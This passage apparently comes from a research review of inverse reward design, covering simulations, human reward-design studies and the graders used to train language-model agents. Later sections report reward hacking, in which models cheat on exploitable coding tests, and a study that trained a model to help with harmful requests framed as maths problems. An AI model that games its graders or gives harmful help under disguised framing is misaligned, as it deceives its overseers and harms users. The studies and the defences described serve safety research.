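In the one-jar example with both proxies equally likely, losing a cake worth $x$ gives a penalty of roughly $\lambda x/2$. Waiting one step avoids this penalty but reduces the average value by 0.01, so the robot makes toast without waiting if $\lambda x$ is below about 0.02, however evenly its belief is divided. It would therefore risk the cake just because the designer happened to write the rewards as small numbers.

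MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to make toast, because both infer new rewards from simulated behaviour. When the planner is nearly optimal, the behaviour a proxy produces doesn't depend on the overall size of its weights. The additive method always made toast. MIRD was more robust than MIRD-IF, and CC-in was more robust than CC-mixed, because mixing the weights creates another imbalance: of the four combinations of toast and cake weights, two favour toast, one favours cake and one favours neither.

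However, MIRD and MIRD-IF sometimes did nothing with the flour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trace this to the step that fits a reward to simulated paths. If all the paths in a sample make toast, the fit can give cake and even dough a negative weight, even though a weight of zero would explain the paths nearly as well. AUP then avoids making dough to protect rewards that penalize it. One-sided samples aren't rare, since with the Beta distribution that MIRD uses and ten paths per sample, about 35% of samples would draw every path from the same proxy.

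The kitchen tests don't cover unseen features, since both proxies apply to the kitchen where the robot acts. They also don't include questions to the designer, even though the only reason to keep the flour is to be able to use the answer.

### Choosing the next environment for a merging car

He and Dragan use information gain to choose the environments in their repeated design process. Their software looks for the environment $M$ that maximises

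$$\mathcal H[w\mid\text{past proxies}]-\mathbb E\big[\mathcal H[w\mid\text{past proxies, new proxy for }M]\big].$$

Here $w$ stands for the true weights. For example, the delivery robot's gravel weight lies between −10 and −1 after the first two sites. If every value in that range is equally likely and the designer makes no mistakes, the site with a 110-metre detour around 20 metres of gravel halves the range and is worth one bit of information. A 40-metre detour splits the range into one ninth and eight ninths, and is worth about half a bit. The site with a 300-metre detour is worth nothing.

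He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost of three lanes, past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward has six features: speed, control effort, position in the lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and driving beyond the road's edge. There are about 274,000 possible development environments, so the software evaluates a random 64 of them in each round. To save computation, it assumes that the designer's next proxy will equal the true reward, but each proposal still takes about four minutes.

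They compared this with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most "difficult" ones, where the other cars and cones are closest. They ran each comparison for nine rounds and repeated it from six random starting environments. They then measured regret in 500 environments from a separate deployment set, on a scale from the best to the worst reward available in each environment.

Choosing environments by information gain gave lower regret than choosing random or difficult ones, in both the independent and the joint mode. It also did better than using the designer's latest proxy. All these differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. In the chosen environments, the robot's current belief would cause unusually high regret compared with the deployment average. Some were fairly empty roads that the difficulty formula rated as easy. In a separate study with robotics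 experts, the method also reduced rule violations.

Liampas got a less encouraging result for joint answers. In that experiment, a simulated person picked from a query of five given rewards for a batch of environments. The robot learned the true reward when the person answered separately for each environment, but it stayed uncertain indefinitely when the person gave a single answer based on the total reward over the batch. The result may differ from He and Dragan's because a designer who can write any proxy can look for one that works everywhere, while each of five given rewards may work in some environments and fail in others.

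*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also learns a common reward from several chosen environments, using expert demonstrations instead of proxies. Its neural-network version shares only the reward across environments. Each environment has its own policy and its own network trained to distinguish that policy's paths from the expert's. The reward can depend on the state but not on the action, because the same action may have different effects in different environments.

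### Designers who follow the robot's model

The active IRD simulations generate Alice's answers with the same likelihood and designer rationality ($\beta=0.5$) that the robot uses to interpret them. Liampas likewise draws answers from a model of a rational chooser. These experiments can show how quickly a robot learns and which questions help most, but not whether it copes with a designer whose mistakes differ from those the model assumes.

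He and Dragan depart from this slightly by giving their simulated designer a $\beta$ of 0.1 divided by the number of environments, while the robot assumes a $\beta$ of 1. With ten environments, the robot overestimates her reliability a hundredfold. They chose the low value because the proxies otherwise approached the true reward too quickly. Their method still worked, which is some evidence of robustness, but the designer's mistakes are still random and independent, so she never misjudges the same feature in every environment.

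A researcher comparing the product rule with its rivals can decide the outcome by choosing the simulator. In the calculated example with two conflicting proxies and $\beta=3$, the product rule gave an 80% probability that the designer was indifferent between gravel and grass. If a simulation draws the true weights from the robot's prior and the proxies from the robot's likelihood, the designer will be indifferent in 80% of the runs that produce this pair of proxies. The product rule would then be perfectly calibrated, and an average of posteriors would look needlessly vague. But if the simulated designer tosses a coin 20% of the time, the right figure is 53%, and inference with a reliability variable would do better.

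A test is more demanding when the proxy's errors don't come from a designer model, because a method then can't succeed just by assuming the right one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds such errors directly. It draws a true reward at random, picks a policy from the worst quarter by true return, and adds a bonus to the three transitions that this policy visits most. The bonus is large enough that optimising the proxy also leads to behaviour in the worst quarter. The three resulting proxies led to policies at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return. However, the experiment repairs the proxies with preference comparisons that still follow the standard choice model exactly.

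### New features across several environments

Liampas also ran the closest existing test of unseen features across several environments. It has six batches of five environments, with two queries per batch, and every new batch contains features absent from the earlier ones. The robot updates its belief one environment at a time, which amounts to the product rule. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. While the robot was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's routes had about half the variance in reward of those chosen by a planner that maximised average reward.

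The timing of this result is puzzling. Each batch gives ten updates, so 40 updates correspond to the end of the fourth batch, before the features of the last two batches had appeared. A robot with independent beliefs about each weight couldn't have known how to treat those features. Perhaps they had little effect in the test environments. Another possibility is that the robot's list of candidate rewards was a limited random sample, as in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments. Learning the weights of the early features could then eliminate every candidate but one, which would also specify weights for the later features. The robot would infer the weight for ice from evidence about gravel, only because no other reward on the list had the right gravel weight.

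As of late 2026, no published simulation appears to compare the product rule, a joint model and a conservative combination on a feature missing from every training environment. Liampas adds new features but varies the planner, not the combination rule. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare seven ways to combine rewards in a single kitchen environment where every feature is present. Simulations by He and Dragan cover both joint and independent design across many environments, but all six features of the driving reward are available throughout.

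## Studies of people designing rewards

A simulated designer makes only the mistakes that a researcher programs, so the case for writing separate rewards also needs evidence from people. Ratner and colleagues compared independent design, in which a person writes one reward per environment, with joint design, in which one reward has to work in all of them. A study by He and Dragan looked at robotics experts who revised a reward as new environments came up. Later studies of people writing or choosing a single reward help test IRD's central assumption, that a proxy produces good behaviour in the environment where its designer tuned it.

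### Five maps and a set of sliders

For their first study, Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each participant worked with five grid maps of coloured terrain and used sliders to set the weight on each colour. Every map showed the path that a hidden true reward produces, and participants had to find weights that made the robot take that path. In independent design, they saw one map at a time and could choose new weights for each, while in joint design they saw all five together and needed one set of weights.

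The researchers then measured regret on 100 new, randomly generated maps. The robot planned with the participant's weights as written after joint design, and with the posterior mean from the product rule after independent design. Independent design led to significantly lower regret (p < 0.01) and took less time in total (p = 0.04), even though participants wrote five rewards instead of one. On a scale for speed and ease of use, participants rated joint design 2.35 on average and independent design 5.49.

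The second study had 60 participants and a simulated robot arm with seven degrees of freedom, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The reward's four features were closeness to the person's head, to their torso and to the vase, and distance from the table. Independent design again took less time, gave lower regret and received higher ratings, all with p < 0.01.

On average across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time, led to 69.8% less regret and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. The ease rating rose by 134% in the grid world, so the rise for the robot arm must have been much smaller.

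### How much of the gain comes from inference

The first comparison put joint design at a disadvantage in two ways. Participants had to satisfy five maps at once, and the robot took their weights literally, whereas it applied Bayesian inference to the independent designs. To separate these effects, Ratner and colleagues also tested augmented joint design, in which the robot runs inference on the joint proxy and plans with the posterior mean.

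In the grid world, inference lowered the regret of the joint proxies, so some of the original gap came from inference. Independent design still had significantly lower regret in both studies (p < 0.001 for the grid world and p < 0.0001 for the arm). People therefore seem to provide better evidence when they work on one environment at a time, although a likelihood with a single exponential instead of separate normalisers might narrow the gap.

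The studies show that independent design with the product rule beats joint design, but they don't compare the product rule with any other way of combining the same proxies. For example, the researchers could have averaged each participant's five sets of weights and had the robot plan with the average, without any inference. That would have shown how much the product rule adds to independent design.

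### When separate rewards save work

Three follow-up studies in the grid world tested when the advantage holds, each with 80 participants split evenly across four conditions. The first study varied the feasible set of each map, which is the set of rewards that produce the displayed path on that map. The five feasible sets were either large or small, and the overlap between them was also either large or small.

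Participants designing independently spent less time on maps with large feasible sets, where many slider settings work. Ratner and colleagues also expected a large overlap to speed up joint design, but the evidence for that was weak (p = 0.11). Across the four conditions, independent design took less time and gave lower regret than joint design. The reduction in regret was significant when the feasible sets were large, but smaller and not significant when they were small. If only a few settings work on each map, finding one is nearly as hard as designing jointly.

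Small feasible sets did lead to lower regret overall. When a participant matches the path on such a map, few wrong rewards remain that would produce the same path. Regret was lowest when both the sets and their overlap were small, and highest when both were large. So the maps that are easiest to tune tend to be the ones that teach the robot least, which is awkward for a method whose selling point is ease. (Each condition used only one set of five maps, so quirks of those particular maps could explain some of the differences.)

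The second follow-up varied how many of the five terrains appeared on each map, from two to five. Independent design did better than joint design with three or four terrains per map, and about the same with two or five. The effect was clearest in the ease ratings, where it remained significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The differences in time and regret did not, although direct comparisons between the two processes supported them.

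The pattern makes sense if we count the ratios a participant has to set. Multiplying all five weights by the same positive number changes nothing, so there are only four. When every map has all five terrains, all four ratios can matter each time, so looking at one map at a time doesn't simplify the problem. With three terrains, a map involves only two ratios, and the participant can ignore the rest. With two terrains, each map involves a single ratio, which is trivial to set, but joint design is also easy because the participant can settle the ratios more or less one by one.

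The third follow-up used three, five, seven or nine maps. Independent design gave lower regret and was rated easier for every number of maps, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five. With three maps, joint design isn't very hard. With more maps, joint design gets harder, but independent design also takes longer because each extra map needs its own reward.

Across the follow-ups, independent design took 25.7% less time and gave 43.6% less regret. The time saving is half that of the two main studies, and the reduction in regret is a little over three fifths as large. Independent design works best when different maps have different terrains, as the original grid maps did because the researchers chose them to resemble typical robotics problems. The smaller figures are a better guide for an engineer who doesn't know whether the features of her own problem are similarly split across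 environments.

### A displayed path makes the task easier

In all of these studies, participants copied a path they could see. Ratner and colleagues did this so that everyone had the same goal and they could calculate regret, and they list it as a limitation. Showing the path removes much of what makes reward design hard. An engineer at a new site has to decide whether a 20-metre detour is worth it, and her answer may change from one day to the next, whereas participants only had to check whether two lines matched. If the desired path is already available, the robot could also learn from it by inverse reinforcement learning, without anyone writing a reward.

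The displayed paths also made serious conflict between proxies unlikely. One hidden reward generated all the paths, so it belonged to every feasible set, and the sets always overlapped. Two proxies could conflict only if a participant failed to match a path. The studies varied the size of the overlap but never tested the case where there is none, which is the case for the delivery robot's three sites. Ratner and colleagues also do not report a test with a terrain missing from every training map.

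The planner used the posterior mean, which ignores the posterior's width, so the regret figures also can't show whether the product rule was overconfident or whether a cautious planner would have done better.

In the grid-world study, everyone did independent design first and then joint design on the same five maps. This fixed order is less of a concern because practice should have helped joint design, if anything. In the robot arm study, the researchers varied the order because they had noticed strong learning effects in a pilot, and independent design still did better.

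### Robotics experts and the merging car

The 14 robotics experts in He and Dragan's study had more freedom, because they designed rewards for the driving behaviour they themselves preferred. All came from He and Dragan's institution and took part over Zoom. They spent ten minutes getting used to the features of the merging-car simulation, then designed rewards over four rounds, each with a new environment. The software chose the environments by expected information gain, at random, or by how close the other cars and the traffic cones were. With three random seeds for each method, this gave 36 individual reward designs. The order of the methods varied.

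The researchers couldn't compute regret here, so they wrote seven tests for driving too fast, driving too slowly, uncomfortable steering or acceleration, hitting a car, hitting an object, leaving the road, and entering the wrong lane. They counted violations at every time step in environments from the deployment set. Rewards designed with the information-gain method led to the fewest violations on average.

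The experts also watched the behaviour their current reward produced in each proposed environment and rated it on a seven-point scale. A worse rating meant the environment was a stronger edge case, where the reward fails in a way the designer hadn't noticed. The information-gain method found stronger edge cases than the method that looked for nearby cars and cones. The latter kept proposing similar crowded roads, which the experts' earlier rewards had probably already dealt with.

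Some of the most highly rated edge cases broke none of the seven rules. In several of these, the car narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating also breaks none of the rules, though few people would want it. The violation counts are therefore a crude measure of what the experts wanted, and the ratings are probably better evidence that the software found real faults in their rewards.

The study compared ways of choosing environments, so it doesn't show whether experts do better with separate rewards or a joint one. It supports the idea that designers learn about their own reward by seeing it fail, which simulated designers with a fixed true reward can't do. But if an expert changes her mind about how the car should drive after seeing an edge case, her earlier and later proxies reflect different wishes, and a model with one true reward would treat the difference as error.

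### Rewards that fail in harder layouts

Most people write rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examines research papers that train driving agents. Eight papers' authors described their design process, and all eight had tuned a linear reward by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their latest reward.

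Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The task was Hungry Thirsty, a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and could train as many agents as time allowed.

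Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 for each step the agent was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for each step it was neither. In the smaller grid, the food is three steps from the water in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. The agent has a 27% chance of becoming thirsty during the three-step walk and a 61% chance during the nine-step walk. With the longer walk, the best policy under this reward is to avoid thirst and never eat.

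Booth and colleagues interpret this as support for inverse reward design, and it is probably the best human evidence that a written reward can be right in one environment and wrong in another. The study doesn't match inverse reward design exactly, because participants wrote one reward for all the layouts instead of tuning one for the easy layout, and the layout changed each time they trained an agent.

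The other five rewards are a problem for IRD because they failed even in the easiest layouts. IRD allows for such mistakes but assumes that they are random and that serious ones are rare. The mistakes in this study had a common cause. Of the 30 participants, 83% ranked the four states from best to worst and gave them numbers in that order, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Being hungry but not thirsty seems better than being hungry and thirsty, so participants give it a fairly high score, and the agent then stays beside the water and collects that score forever.

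A person with this habit would probably repeat it in every environment, so her proxies would share an error, which the product rule doesn't account for. Booth and colleagues suggest extending IRD with a model of such systematic errors.

### Similar weights and different landings

IRD uses only the behaviour that the written numbers produce, not the numbers themselves. Two small studies suggest this is sensible, because practitioners find it hard to predict behaviour from the numbers. The first, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 practitioners on pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, asking which one better matched an expert's ranking of 12 example runs. When participants had only the functions and the ranked runs, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than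 chance. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

In the second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. They studied 15 pairs of video clips, each with an expert's preference, and adjusted the weights until their reward ranked the clips well enough. Six of them also saw a score for how closely their reward agreed with the expert. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad an average of 63% of the time for participants who saw the score and 20% for the other five.

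Here are five of the 11 rewards. Negative weights on distance, speed and tilt reward the lander for getting closer to the pad, slowing down and straightening up.

| Distance | Speed | Tilt | Leg contact | Side engine | Main engine | Crash | Safe landing | Landed on pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 0% |
| −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 100% |
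| −10 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −25 | 78 | 100% |
| −100 | −5 | −100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 10,000 | 99% |
| −2,000 | −10 | −10 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

The first two rewards have the same weights on distance, leg contact, crashing and landing, yet the agent never landed on the pad with the first and always did with the second. With the last four, the agent almost always landed, but the size of the landing weight relative to the distance weight ranges from 0.5 to 100. Averaging the weights, or treating them as noisy measurements of the true weights, would therefore make little sense. A method that compares behaviour would show that the last four rewards share the same main goal and that the first differs from them.

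However, the participants never watched an agent trained on their reward, because training takes too long for an interactive session. Five of the 11 rewards never produced a landing on the pad, and one of them rewarded crashing, with a weight of +20. IRD assumes that the designer more or less approved of the behaviour her proxy produces, so from these proxies it would infer that she doesn't mind missing the pad. Agreement with the expert's clips isn't a reliable replacement for watching the agent, either. The first reward in the table agreed with the clips slightly better than the second (0.68 versus 0.62, on a scale from −1 to 1).

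So IRD's likelihood suits a proxy whose behaviour the designer has checked. For an unchecked proxy, it would be safer to assume a much lower $\beta$ or to allow explicitly for the designer's carelessness.

### Faults that the designer can't see

Even a designer who watches the agent may see different behaviour from what the inference software calculates. IRD usually assumes that the robot plans optimally with the proxy. In reinforcement learning, the designer sees an agent part-way through learning, with a particular algorithm and settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents on the same Hungry Thirsty reward with two discount factors, which set how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.8, the agents scored about seven times as much on the true task as with 0.99. Software that assumes the wrong factor would therefore infer that the designer approved of behaviour she never saw. The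 information the software needs is often missing. Of the ten papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one thoroughly specified its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

Designers also tailor rewards to the algorithm they are using. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant replaced a reward that scored about 138,000 in this test with one that scored about 1,000. The final reward may have suited the participant's own settings, so this doesn't show that people make their rewards worse over time. But it weakens the case for trusting only the latest reward.

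Some failures are also hard to see on video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which language models write and revise the rewards, and two of its authors rated videos of the results. Their judgements of whether the robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with benchmark scores for simple manipulation, but only at 0.36 for simulated care tasks and 0.26 for humanoid robots. In one care task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. With just two raters, the correlations are rough, but the problem is plausible. A designer who can't see force will approve a painful scratch every time. The same person can be a good judge of whether a robot has pressed a button and a poor judge of how hard it presses on an arm, so using one value of $\beta$ for all environments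 would miss this difference.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) raises the more basic objection that the designer may be wrong about how the environment works. Suppose she believes that the left switch opens the door and the right one sets off an alarm, when the reverse is true. The paper proves that no reward can then produce the behaviour she expects in both the world she imagines and the real one, and concludes that this rules out methods like IRD. This conclusion seems too strong if she tunes the reward by watching the real robot, since she would hear the alarm. The objection does apply if the inference software assumes she had the real site in mind when she actually wrote the reward from her own idea of the site, or in a simulator with the switches reversed. The paper's experiments used simulated people and a simplified form of IRD without a posterior, so they give little evidence of how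 often this happens or how much harm it does.

A more structured process might prevent some of these errors. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose that designers first list their objectives and ask why each one matters, then choose measurable outcomes, and only then set the weights by answering questions about pairs of imagined outcomes. Each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining possible weights. Shi and Knox haven't yet tested the process on people. Either answer to a question always leaves some weights possible, so a designer's answers can never contradict each other. They present this consistency as an advantage, but it also means that a mistaken answer can permanently exclude the true weights without any sign of error. If the designer wrote separate proxies for separate sites, the same mistake could show up as a conflict between them.

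## Per-environment rewards in the training of current AI agents

Companies that train language models as agents already write separate rewards for separate environments, and they write far more of them than any designer in these studies. A language model acts as an agent when software lets it run commands, search the web or use other tools. An environment here is a set of tasks and the tools for attempting them, and a program called a *grader* or verifier scores each attempt. The grader is a proxy reward because somebody wrote it for one environment and it scores only attempts made there. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a single network to score well in all the environments, without computing a distribution over what the graders' writers want.

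### Thousands of environments

NVIDIA's report on its open model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 environments and 37 datasets covering mathematics, coding, safety, puzzles and several kinds of tool use. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments based on real software problems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes about 81,000 tasks in coding, web search and notebook calculations, plus 1,827 environments built by an AI agent. That agent collects data on a topic such as travel, writes tools for looking it up, and invents a task along with a program that checks the answer. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's restaurant meals must total less than 350 yuan.

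Graders vary with the task. For software repairs, the grader usually runs tests and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek uses a language model as a judge, with a separate list of criteria for each prompt. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained is also the judge. For general tasks, GLM-5's developers combine three kinds of grader: fixed rules, which they describe as precise but narrow; reward models that output a score, which they describe as steady but easier to exploit; and judges that reason in text, which they describe as harder to exploit but noisier.

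Many different people write these graders. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) recommends treating environments like datasets, so that engineers can develop and test them separately from the training software. Outside companies also sell environments. Inverse reward design, however, assumes that one designer with one true reward wrote all the proxies.

### What the weighted sum optimises

Leaving aside some technical limits on the size of each update, mixed training maximises

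$$J(\theta)=\sum_e p_e\;\mathbb E_{x\sim D_e,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_e(x,y)\big].$$

Here $D_e$ is the set of tasks in environment $e$, $p_e$ is that environment's share of the training tasks, $y$ is an attempt by the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $R_e$ is the grader. The developers choose the shares. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, for example, mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools have roughly equal shares.

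The scale of each grader also acts as a weight, unless the developers remove it. Several laboratories use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt has an *advantage*, which measures how much better it scored than the group, and training makes the actions in high-advantage attempts more likely. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses the first formula below and GLM-5 the second:

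$$\hat A_i=R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R),\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

Adding a constant to a grader's scores changes neither advantage. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies the first advantage by ten and leaves the second unchanged.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the trade-off between environments for reasons unrelated to what the designers want. If the model passes a task with probability $q$, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail grader is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. With large groups, training then increases $2\arcsin\sqrt q$ instead of $q$, because the derivative of that function is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. A small gain in the pass rate on a task that the model passes 2% of the time counts about 3.6 times as much as the same gain on one it passes half the time. This weighting may still be useful for learning.

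*AgentRL* (2025) normalises advantages again across all the attempts in a batch that belong to the same task type, giving each type's advantages a mean of zero and a variance of one. According to *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this stops types with large advantages from dominating, but ignores differences in how far the model has progressed on each type. *GoLongRL* (2026) warns against scaling by the variance of raw rewards pooled across prompts. If a model always passes half the prompts and always fails the other half, a pass-or-fail grader produces the maximum pooled variance, yet no prompt provides a learning signal.

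### Conflicting graders and a single policy

Suppose the delivery robot's engineer trained one network with all three of her proxies. It would learn to take the paved route at the business park and drive over gravel at the other two sites. The gravel weights of −2 and −0.1 are conflicting evidence about the one true weight, but a policy that can tell the sites apart can follow each site's proxy there. Maximizing the weighted sum requires a compromise only if the policy can't distinguish the environments or the network can't learn both behaviours. So training can succeed at every site without revealing that the rewards conflict.

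In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with opposite rewards for two versions of each harmful request. One version was in plain language and the other looked like a mathematics problem. The grader penalised the model for helping with the plain version and rewarded it for helping with the mathematical one. After 60 training steps, the rate of seriously harmful answers to new mathematical requests had risen from 8% to 82%, while the rate for plain requests had barely changed. The behaviour also spread somewhat to requests written as code, which neither reward covered.

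A model with one true weight on harmful help would have treated these rewards as conflicting. That would have been a useful warning in this case, but the same conflict would appear whenever a designer had a good reason to want different behaviour in two environments.

### Training together or through specialists

NVIDIA found that training Nemotron 3 Super on all its environments at once gave stable gains, while training on a single environment severely damaged performance on other benchmarks. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that simultaneous training was also less prone than training in stages to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

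Some developers have since moved the mixing to a later step. DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced mixed reinforcement learning entirely with distillation, in which one student model learns from several specialists. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses both. After a mixed stage, NVIDIA trains specialist teachers and sends each prompt to the teacher responsible for that environment. The student writes a response, and the advantage of each token (a word or part of one) is

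$$\hat A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid c_t)-\log\pi_S(y_t\mid c_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ the student and $c_t$ the text before token $y_t$. All the teachers' signals are in the same units, so the graders' original scales no longer matter at this step. The prompt shares still do. In the first round, these were 35% for agent tasks, 25% for reasoning, 20% for alignment with human preferences and 15% for using tools on images.

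The other 5% came from environments that no specialist covered. For these, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student from the start of the round, which discourages change without supplying new information. This resembles the cautious planner that uses its training behaviour as a reference point. Each prompt has only one teacher, so there is no need to compromise between teachers, unlike in *MORAL*, where several experts influence the agent's behaviour in the same environment.

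### Situations that no grader covers

A grader affects tasks outside its environment only through what the network learns from it. IRD leaves the weight on an unseen feature at its prior, so a planner can use the width of the posterior to judge when to be careful. The network's behaviour in a new situation depends on its earlier training and on how it generalises, and the network provides no such posterior.

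Training on per-environment rewards often generalises well to other tasks. *RLVE* (2025) trained a small model on 400 environments at once and improved its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training instead gained only 0.49 points, with more than three times the computation. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on single requests improved the score on a benchmark of longer conversations by 8.3 points.

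The rewards in *LegoEnv* (2026) do not cover requests that an agent should decline. Every request requires the agent to change some data, and the graders can fail it for making particular changes but never for carrying out the request at all. After supervised training on this material, two models scored five to eight points lower on a test of recognising irrelevant requests, because nothing had rewarded declining. The same graders later provided the rewards for reinforcement learning on 1,516 environments. The pass rate on separate tasks rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 steps and then levelled off, while the training reward kept rising. A rising training reward is therefore poor evidence that the agent is still learning anything useful outside the training environments.

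### When a grader rewards cheating

Khursheed and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b in coding environments where the model could pass the tests by exploiting them. They then gave it new programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating or writing code for the special cases. On one set of short problems, the cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. It rose only slightly on a set of larger software repairs and on a set of mostly non-coding tasks with exploitable grading rules. In this experiment, the cheating spread mainly to tasks similar to those used in training.

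Models that had first learned a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations, still learned to cheat on the coding problems when given the same training. On the non-coding tasks, they cheated less than gpt-oss-20b did after that training. Mixing in more training with a judge that rewarded following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. One plausible reason is that each reward applies only to its own prompts, so the judge never penalised cheating in the exploitable environments. The study used one small model, and the result might differ for larger ones.

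Developers try to repair the graders. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running the tests in a separate environment that the agent can't alter, removing traces of the reference solution, and using another model to look for cheating. An attempt that this model classifies as a successful hack gets zero reward. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training system quarantines any environment whose judge drifts from a separate check. Quarantine roughly corresponds to the reliability variable for a careless proxy, except that the system either keeps an environment or drops it entirely.

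IRD alone wouldn't solve the problem of exploitable graders, because such a grader leads to bad behaviour even in the environment it was written for. If the inference software treated the cheating as behaviour that the designer had checked, it would infer that she wanted the agent to cheat. Somebody would first have to look at what the trained agent does and reject the cheating.

### Automated reward design

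Some systems automate that inspection. The Reward Design Agent (RDA), by Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, writes reward code for simulated robots. Given an environment $E$ and an instruction $I$, it searches for

$$R^\star\in\arg\max_R\;S\big(L(E,R),\,I\big),$$

where $L$ trains a policy with reward $R$ and $S$ scores how well the policy follows the instruction. A model that can interpret images and text first divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards. The software trains a policy with each, and the model watches videos of the results, scores every subtask and describes what went wrong. It then revises the best reward and repeats the process, for five rounds in total.

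In one task, a humanoid robot has to push a package with its hands. With an early reward, the robot got the package to its destination every time, but leaned on it with its torso. RDA detected this in the videos and made the reward for forward movement depend on contact with both hands. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using numerical statistics, and 0.25 for rewards written by people. RDA completed the tasks slightly less often than Eureka. The final instruction scores came from a model related to the one RDA uses and made by the same company, so the two models may miss the same errors.

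Each RDA search produces one reward for one instruction in one environment and has no effect on the next search, so RDA doesn't infer intent across environments. It also has trouble with conflicts within a task. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it. But RDA's rewards suit IRD better than most hand-written ones, because the behaviour they produce has been checked. One could treat them as proxies and infer a common reward from them, which Lee and colleagues don't attempt.

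### Obstacles to inverse reward design

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys research on inferring rewards from behaviour for language models. As of early December 2026, however, no published work appears to apply inverse reward design to the graders of a language-model agent.

Computation is one reason. The IRD likelihood needs a plan for each alternative proxy, and for these agents each plan takes a full reinforcement learning run. A thousand alternatives for each of Nemotron 3 Super's 21 environments would take 21,000 runs. DeepSeek spent more than a tenth as much on V3.2's later training as on its pre-training, and testing a different set of graders would mean repeating most of that later training. RDA already trains 20 or 40 policies per search. Its rejected candidates could serve as a small sample of alternatives, but the sample would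 be biased because the search concentrates on rewards that work.

The rewards are also not linear in any obvious features. Passing nine tests out of ten usually earns no reward, and the restaurant budget in the Hangzhou task applies only if the hotel is expensive. A designer could define a feature "meets the budget rule", but it would exist only in that task. If every grader has its own features, multiplying the likelihoods doesn't help the agent use evidence from one environment to infer the reward in another. The graders mostly omit the features that matter in every environment, such as whether the agent deceived the user or tampered with the tests.

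The network's activations might serve as shared features, much as IRD used 50 unlabelled numbers per cell in Lavaland. But a large model has thousands of activations for every token, and the training environments would leave the reward for many combinations of them undetermined. A worst-case planner could then find a plausible reward that penalises almost any new action, so the agent would do very little. To avoid this, the designer would need a prior over which combinations matter.
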